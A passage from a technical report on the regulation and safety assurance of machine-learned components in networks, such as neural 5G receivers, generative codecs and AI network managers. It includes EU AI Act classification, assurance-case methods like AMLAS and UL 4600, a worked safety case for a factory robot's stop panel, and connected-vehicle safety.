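| AI that controls fire alarms in a critical cloud-computing centre | High-risk |
| AI that sets priorities for dispatching ambulances | High-risk, under a separate emergency-services category |

An agent could become high-risk if an operator gave it more tasks, because the Commission treats several linked AI systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an agent that only saved energy would not be high-risk, but it could be if it also shut down overheating equipment to prevent a fire.

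The focus on physical integrity leaves a gap. The 2025 Optus outage blocked emergency calls without physically damaging the network. If an AI agent had made the change that caused the outage while trying to improve the network, the draft would probably not have classed the agent as high-risk, even though the category's stated aim is to address failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale.

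Some of the Commission's road-traffic examples would support a broader reading. One high-risk example is a traffic-control system whose malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A network manager that blocked calls for those ambulances could do comparable harm. Another high-risk example is a translation tool that helps drivers and a control centre understand each other. A learned speech codec on the same link could also change what people hear, so there seems to be little reason to treat only the translation tool as high-risk.

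SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's general guidance, AI can also qualify as a safety component solely because its failure would endanger people or property, even if it was not intended for safety. That could cover AI that manages a network and whose mistakes block emergency calls. But the chapter on critical infrastructure requires a direct protective function, and the Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component after the draft guidelines came out. The final guidelines may therefore treat this way of qualifying differently.

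The narrow approach is also defensible, because an operator may use many optimisers and most of their mistakes only slow the network down. Classing them all as high-risk would be expensive and might distract from the few that can block urgent messages. It would probably be better to base the classification on whether an agent can change the route or priority of emergency traffic.

Even if a critical-infrastructure system were classed as high-risk, its supplier would generally assess it, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that the Omnibus lists for assessment by outside bodies.

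### Duties that apply with or without AI

Other laws fill part of the gap by regulating the result, regardless of the technology used. The EU's Electronic Communications Code requires member states to ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. A learned scheduler's failure does not excuse an operator from this duty.

Machinery law likewise puts the responsibility on the machine. The current Machinery Directive requires a machine under wireless control to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it in January 2027, requires third-party assessment of safety components that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. A predictor that kept learning while it set the robot's timeout would probably need this assessment, but it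 is less clear whether a model with frozen weights would.

Suppliers also face claims for damages. New EU liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A harmful update can count as a defect if the manufacturer controlled it.

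Australia has already enforced a duty of this kind. Its binding emergency-call rules require telecoms companies to give callers access to the Triple Zero emergency service and to check on people whose calls failed during a major outage. After the November 2023 Optus outage, the communications regulator found that 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero and that Optus had failed to make 369 welfare checks. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

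The Australian rules would apply whether a human mistake, a faulty router or an AI agent caused the failure, so nobody has to decide whether the agent is a safety component. They therefore suit a failure like Optus's better than the AI Act's current draft guidance does. However, the penalty did not prevent the September 2025 outage, and a duty to connect calls does not specify what evidence an engineer should collect before letting an agent change the network.

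## What would have to be shown before such a system is trusted?

An operator would have to show that people stay safe when the learned component fails, and that failures are rare enough for the equipment to be useful. The usual way to show this is with an assurance case, which *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines as a structured, auditable collection of arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety and security.

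A good case also lists its assumptions and its defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, a month without trouble is evidence that a receiver works in a particular factory, but the factory may later install a machine that reflects radio waves differently. *E-LENS* (2025) adds that a case for machine learning needs continual updating, because the data and the model's performance change.

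### Writing the argument down

Many industries draw assurance cases as trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists GSN's main elements, and the table applies them to the hypothetical factory.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The arm stops when a worker presses the button |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one | Consider wrong, late and missing messages separately |
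| Solution | Points to evidence | Test report for the robot's timer |
| Context | Sets the scope | One hall, with the arm moving at up to 2 metres per second |
| Assumption | States something accepted without evidence | The hall's layout stays the same |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | The timer is simple enough to test thoroughly |

A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks an argument that still needs work, so a reader can quickly find the gaps.

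*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) gives the example of a heating system whose top goal, that the system is always safe, rests on separate claims about the controller and the monitor, plus a claim that the two are independent. The independence claim would be easy to forget, and it would be only partly true for Elnashar's pair of receivers because they share an antenna and a decoder.

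### AMLAS and UL 4600

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. For a neural receiver, the six stages would look roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** Engineers decide what the wider system needs from the receiver.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as "never lose three messages in a row with any permitted pilot pattern".
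3. **Data.** They specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and record their choices.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on new data or prove some of its properties.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on the real hardware, test the whole system and monitor their assumptions in service.

Scoping can save the most work. Hawkins and colleagues note that backup from conventional components may reduce the burden on the learned one. In the factory, the robot's timer and message checks leave the receiver with almost no safety requirement, although it must still prevent unnecessary stops.

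AMLAS assumes that engineers have already set the right safety requirements for the component. It also leaves them to argue that the test equipment represents the real system. It focuses mainly on supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it suits a receiver with frozen weights better than one that keeps learning or a scheduler trained by trial and error.

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes it as goal-based, so a developer could argue, for example, that a vehicle avoids pedestrians by steering around them, or by stopping if it can't. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers any infrastructure and services that the vehicle's safety relies on, which could include a mobile network. It excludes risks from people driving or supervising the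 vehicle, so it only partly covers remote driving. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

There appears to be no published assurance case for a learned communication component. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) names healthcare, automotive and aerospace as fields that have used AMLAS.

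The closest work in telecoms may be Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks*. They built a process that trains a model in a digital twin, checks it and then lets the operator decide whether to deploy it. Their example, a small network that identifies which of two applications a user is running, was right 99 percent of the time in simulation. A formal check then tested whether small disturbances to the inputs could change the answer, and ruled this out for only about 51 percent of the correctly classified cases.

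The other 49 percent are not necessarily fragile, because the method calculates cautious bounds and can fail to prove a property that holds. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set no pass mark for the check. In an assurance case, someone would have to set the required percentage beforehand and justify it by the harm a wrong answer could do.

### A case for the stop panel

The case below is for one robot arm, one handheld panel and a private 5G network with a neural receiver in the base station. The numbers are illustrative, except for the limit on undetected errors, which comes from the OPC Foundation's calculation.

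| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | One surveyed hall; a panel at walking speed; one or two pilot symbols per slot; one fixed version of the receiver |
| Hazard | The arm hits a worker after someone has pressed the stop button |
| Safe state | The arm stands still |
| Timeout | 30 milliseconds |
| Undetected errors | At most 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Unnecessary stops | At most one in 30 days |
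| Monitor's response | Back to the conventional receiver within 10 milliseconds of a lost message |
| Trigger for one slot | An unapproved setting, or receivers that disagree on more than 5 percent of bits |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Disagreement in more than half of the slots over one second |

The machine maker has to show that even the safe state is safe. A stopped arm can pin someone against a wall, so the maker has to show that a co-worker can free them.

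Under OPC UA Safety, communication can delay braking by up to twice the timeout plus one controller cycle. With a 30-millisecond timeout and a 10-millisecond cycle, that is 70 milliseconds, during which the arm travels 14 centimetres. The machine maker has to include this travel in the distance between the arm and the worker.

The limit on unnecessary stops can also affect safety, because workers who see the arm stop for no reason every day may look for a way to bypass the panel.

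The withdrawal trigger turns the neural receiver off until an engineer has investigated. A trigger at 50 percent falls between the rates in Elnashar's tests. Those rates were at least 84 percent with three pilot symbols and a good signal, and at most 24 percent on average where the receivers performed equally well. Weak signals might set off the trigger unnecessarily, but this would do little harm because the conventional receiver would work just as well.

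The monitor would miss milder problems. With QPSK, a simple modulation, the conventional receiver did better than the neural one, but Elnashar's detector rejected the neural receiver in only 2 percent of slots. A stop message is short and urgent, so the panel would probably send it with QPSK. If other neural receivers have the same weakness, the operator should process stop messages with the conventional receiver and keep the neural one for other traffic.

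If the operator used the neural receiver for stop messages anyway, the case would need these claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Could present evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops when valid replies cease | Certification of the timer, controller and brakes | Yes |
| Undetected errors stay below the limit | The OPC Foundation's calculation, plus tests of the receiver's error patterns | Mostly; the tests are missing |
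| The network cannot use the safety CRC | Encryption between the panel and the robot | Yes |
| A request and its reply take less than 30 milliseconds | Measurements in the hall | No |
| The monitor responds within 10 milliseconds | Timing on the base station's own hardware | No |
| The conventional receiver works when the neural one fails | Trials in the hall | Only in simulation |
| There is at most one unnecessary stop in 30 days | 90 days of operation without one | Not yet, but the test is practical |
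| The list of operating conditions is complete | Site survey and incident records | Never fully |

Safety depends on the claims about the timer, the undetected errors and the safety CRC, which are the best supported. If any other claim is false, the arm stops too often, but it still stops when it should.

The two timing claims fail by a wide margin. Delays on the private 5G network that Beuster and colleagues tested reached 61 milliseconds, and Elnashar's neural receiver would take the whole timeout to process a single slot, even if the rest of the network were perfect. A timeout of 65 milliseconds would cover the network's delays, but the arm could then travel 28 centimetres before braking, and the neural receiver's processing time would add to those delays.

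### If the machine cannot stop safely

If the network controlled a remotely driven car instead of the arm, stopping could cause a crash, so the claim about the timer would no longer show that people are safe. If every lost connection were dangerous, a link that failed once a year would fail about 1,100 times too often for SIL 3.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can act without the remote driver to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

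They use the example of a self-driving car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and asks a remote driver for help. If the connection fails halfway through, the remote driver can't steer, and the automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might hit a construction worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a car braking in a straight line on a city street with another vehicle behind it, and judged this unsafe under their assumptions.

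The car's maker would therefore need new evidence that, on each part of the route, the car can detect a lost connection, find a place to stop using its own sensors, and get there at acceptable risk. If it can do all three, the network again affects only how often the car stops.

This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but it makes the backup system harder to build. The car may need remote help because its automation cannot make sense of the scene, and the backup has to find a safe stopping place in the same scene. Finding somewhere to stop is easier than driving through, but the backup must still recognise people and traffic. Where it can't, the operator would have to stop using the route.

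### If a model reconstructs the content

Suppose the robot may restart only when a camera shows an empty work area, and a generative codec compresses the picture. The limit on undetected errors still applies to the transmitted bits, but it doesn't cover the decoder leaving a person out of the picture.

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) distinguishes between having no information about an area and knowing that the area is clear. A generative decoder can erase this distinction by filling an uncertain patch with plausible empty floor.

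The safety case would need a measured upper limit on how often the codec removes a person from a picture, for stated lighting, distances, clothing and compression. Demonstrating a limit of one in 100,000, for example, would take about 300,000 independent pictures of people without a failure. No codec appears to have a published figure of this kind.

A safety scanner that sends "clear" or "not clear" as an exact value would avoid the problem. The codec could then carry only the video that people watch.

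### If AI also manages the network

The case applies to one configuration, which an AI manager could change at any time. The manager might switch to three pilot symbols to improve reception for fast-moving vehicles, or reduce the capacity reserved for stop messages. After either change, the arm would still stop when it should, but the evidence about unnecessary stops would no longer apply.

The operator would need to show that the manager cannot change any setting on which the case depends, including the permitted pilot patterns, the reserved capacity, the version of the receiver and the monitor's thresholds. Conventional access controls can enforce this, and an assessor can check them without understanding the AI. For every other setting, the operator would need either to have evidence that changing it does not affect stop messages or to run a test stop after each change.

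A manager that can adjust both the neural receiver and its monitor also undermines the claim that the two are independent. If the manager can change the robot's timeout or update its safety controller, it becomes part of the safety function, so the argument for leaving the manager uncertified no longer holds.

### Who has to supply the evidence

No single company has all the evidence for the stop panel's case.

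| Party | Evidence it should supply |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Conditions in the training data, known failures, and proof that training did not reward passing the safety CRC |
| Equipment vendor | Tests on the real hardware, the monitor's response time, and a working fallback |
| Network operator | Site settings, records of every change, and separate counts of late and lost stop messages |
| Machine maker | Hazard analysis, stopping distance, timeout, and certified devices at both ends |
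| Assessor | An independent judgment of whether the argument holds, including a search for defeaters |

The machine maker is best placed to assemble the assurance case, because only it knows what happens when a message fails to arrive. It also needs a contract that requires its suppliers to report changes. Otherwise, a vendor could update the receiver without telling the machine maker, and the case would no longer match the product.

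In 2021, 5GAA compared two kinds of channel for connected vehicles. In a closed channel, every part of the network meets IEC 61508. The alternative is an open channel, 5GAA's term for a black channel. 5GAA found the closed channel very difficult in practice for mobile networks, because certifying every part is costly and could hold back new technology. As a compromise, it suggested an uncertified network that reliably reports its own condition to the vehicle.

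An open channel cannot catch mistakes made by the sender. For these, 5GAA proposed "mutual trust", in which the receiving vehicle can judge whether the information is good enough for its purpose. This could be done by issuing special security certificates only to senders that guarantee accurate data, or by labelling each item in a message with the highest ASIL for which it is suitable.

5GAA also asked who should design the safety of a system whose parts come from competing companies. An industry body could set common rules for the whole system, but agreement would take a long time. Alternatively, each manufacturer could make its own decisions and send signed safety information with its messages. This would be faster, but products from different groups might not work well together. The problem is easier in a factory, where the owner can choose all the suppliers and impose one set of rules.

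Little of this was settled by 2025. In its February 2025 follow-up, 5GAA acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated the trust requirements or standardised a way to share the evidence. It proposed three ways of sending that evidence, according to how quickly the information changes:

- The authority that approves a vehicle would issue certificates for fixed facts, such as what its sensors can do.
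- The vehicle would send a notice when it enters or leaves the conditions it was designed for.
- Each message could report the current health of the components behind it.

The information would have to be specific. In 5GAA's example, a sensor built to follow the car ahead may have blind spots that are harmless in that role but make its data unsuitable for keeping another car in its lane. 5GAA had not worked out how to describe such limits so that every receiver interprets them the same way. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) also raises the questions of who would issue certificates and whether they should cover a function, a class of functions or a whole company.

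5GAA also concluded in 2021 that ISO 26262 needed updating for connected vehicles, because it assumes that one manufacturer controls the whole system. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) reported that work on a third edition was just starting, with publication likely in late 2027.

Liability raises similar questions. According to 5GAA, liability in 2021 lay with the manufacturer of the part that triggers the dangerous action, such as the brakes. 5GAA suggested it might shift to a remote driver who controls a vehicle with damaged sensors. That seems harsh if the driver acted on a false picture from a learned codec.

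### Updates and incidents

Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. New weights in the stop panel would not affect the evidence for the timer or the encryption. The error calculation would also remain valid, as long as nobody had trained the new version to satisfy the safety CRC. But every claim about delays, stops and the monitor would need new evidence.

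The 90-day test therefore limits how often the operator can update. An operator with one panel who retrained every month could never finish the test. Ten panels would finish it in nine days, but the result would be weaker than it looks because panels in the same hall share many conditions. The operator could also try an update on less critical traffic first while the tested version continues to handle stop messages.

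The base station should accept only approved versions and keep the previous one ready and tested.

UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether a claim in the safety case still holds. According to UL, the third edition defines one form of these indicators more precisely and adds requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident. For the stop panel, useful indicators would be the number of unnecessary stops, the longest run of lost messages and the share of slots in which the monitor rejected the neural receiver.

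The number of messages that fail the safety CRC is another good indicator, but a fall can be as worrying as a rise. A sudden drop to almost zero might mean that the link has improved, or that someone has turned off the encryption and the network has started using the safety CRC to choose between possible messages, which would hide errors from the robot.

Reports have to reach the model developer as well as the factory's own engineers, because a fault found at one factory, such as three pilot symbols disabling the receiver, is present at every other site with the same weights. The operator should also report near misses, such as an arm that stopped late with nobody nearby, since injuries alone would provide too little evidence and would provide it too late.

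### From shadow operation to safety use

Hawkins and colleagues list shadow deployment as one way to test a system in its real environment. For the stop panel, a cautious introduction could have four stages:

1. **Shadow operation.** The neural receiver processes live signals, but the network uses only the conventional receiver's output. Engineers move on when the neural receiver meets its targets in every listed condition and is fast enough.
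2. **Ordinary traffic.** The neural receiver handles data that the factory can afford to lose. Engineers trigger faults deliberately to check that the monitor and fallback respond in time.
3. **Stop messages without people at risk.** The neural receiver handles stop messages while a fence keeps workers away from the arm. The factory completes the 90-day test.
4. **Safety use.** Workers enter the area. The conventional receiver keeps running as a backup, and the indicators remain in use.

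Each stage also needs a rule for when to return to an earlier one. For instance, two unnecessary stops within 30 days might send the receiver back to ordinary traffic. The trial should halt if the robot wrongly accepts a message.

The arm's safety should not depend on these stages, because the timer and the message checks must work from the first day. The stages show whether the neural receiver is reliable enough to be worth using.

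### Certify the component or confine it?

The case above confines the neural receiver so that its failures cannot make the robot dangerous. The alternative is to certify the learned component itself.

Confinement lets a supplier improve the receiver without reopening the whole safety case, and lets an assessor rely on established methods. But the factory has to accept some unnecessary stops, pay for a second receiver and reserve enough capacity for the fallback. A remote-driving company may lose routes where its vehicles cannot stop safely by themselves.

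Confinement can also remove the main benefit of communication. 5GAA gives the example of a vehicle that receives an emergency-brake warning from beyond its line of sight. If the vehicle has to confirm the danger with its own sensors before acting, it loses much of the advantage of an early warning.

A partial solution is to let uncertain information make a vehicle more cautious but never less cautious. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* reports that even unreliable hazard data from outside the vehicle improved safety and comfort without weakening the vehicle's basic safety guarantees. This works for slowing gently before a bend but less well for hard braking, because braking hard on a false warning could cause a rear-end crash.

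Certification could in principle allow the vehicle to act on the warning at once, or to drive faster when a learned model forecasts a good connection. But it would demand much more of the developer, who would need evidence about rare failures that testing alone cannot provide, new evidence after each update, and standards that are still partly in draft. The certificate would still cover only the listed conditions.

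Confinement is clearly the better choice for the stop panel, because stopping is safe and a faster receiver adds little when the message is only a few bytes. Certification is worth attempting only where the benefit depends on trusting the component, and preferably for a small model with a narrow task. A 30-parameter receiver like the one Wiesmayr and colleagues tested would be a more realistic candidate than a network with a million parameters.
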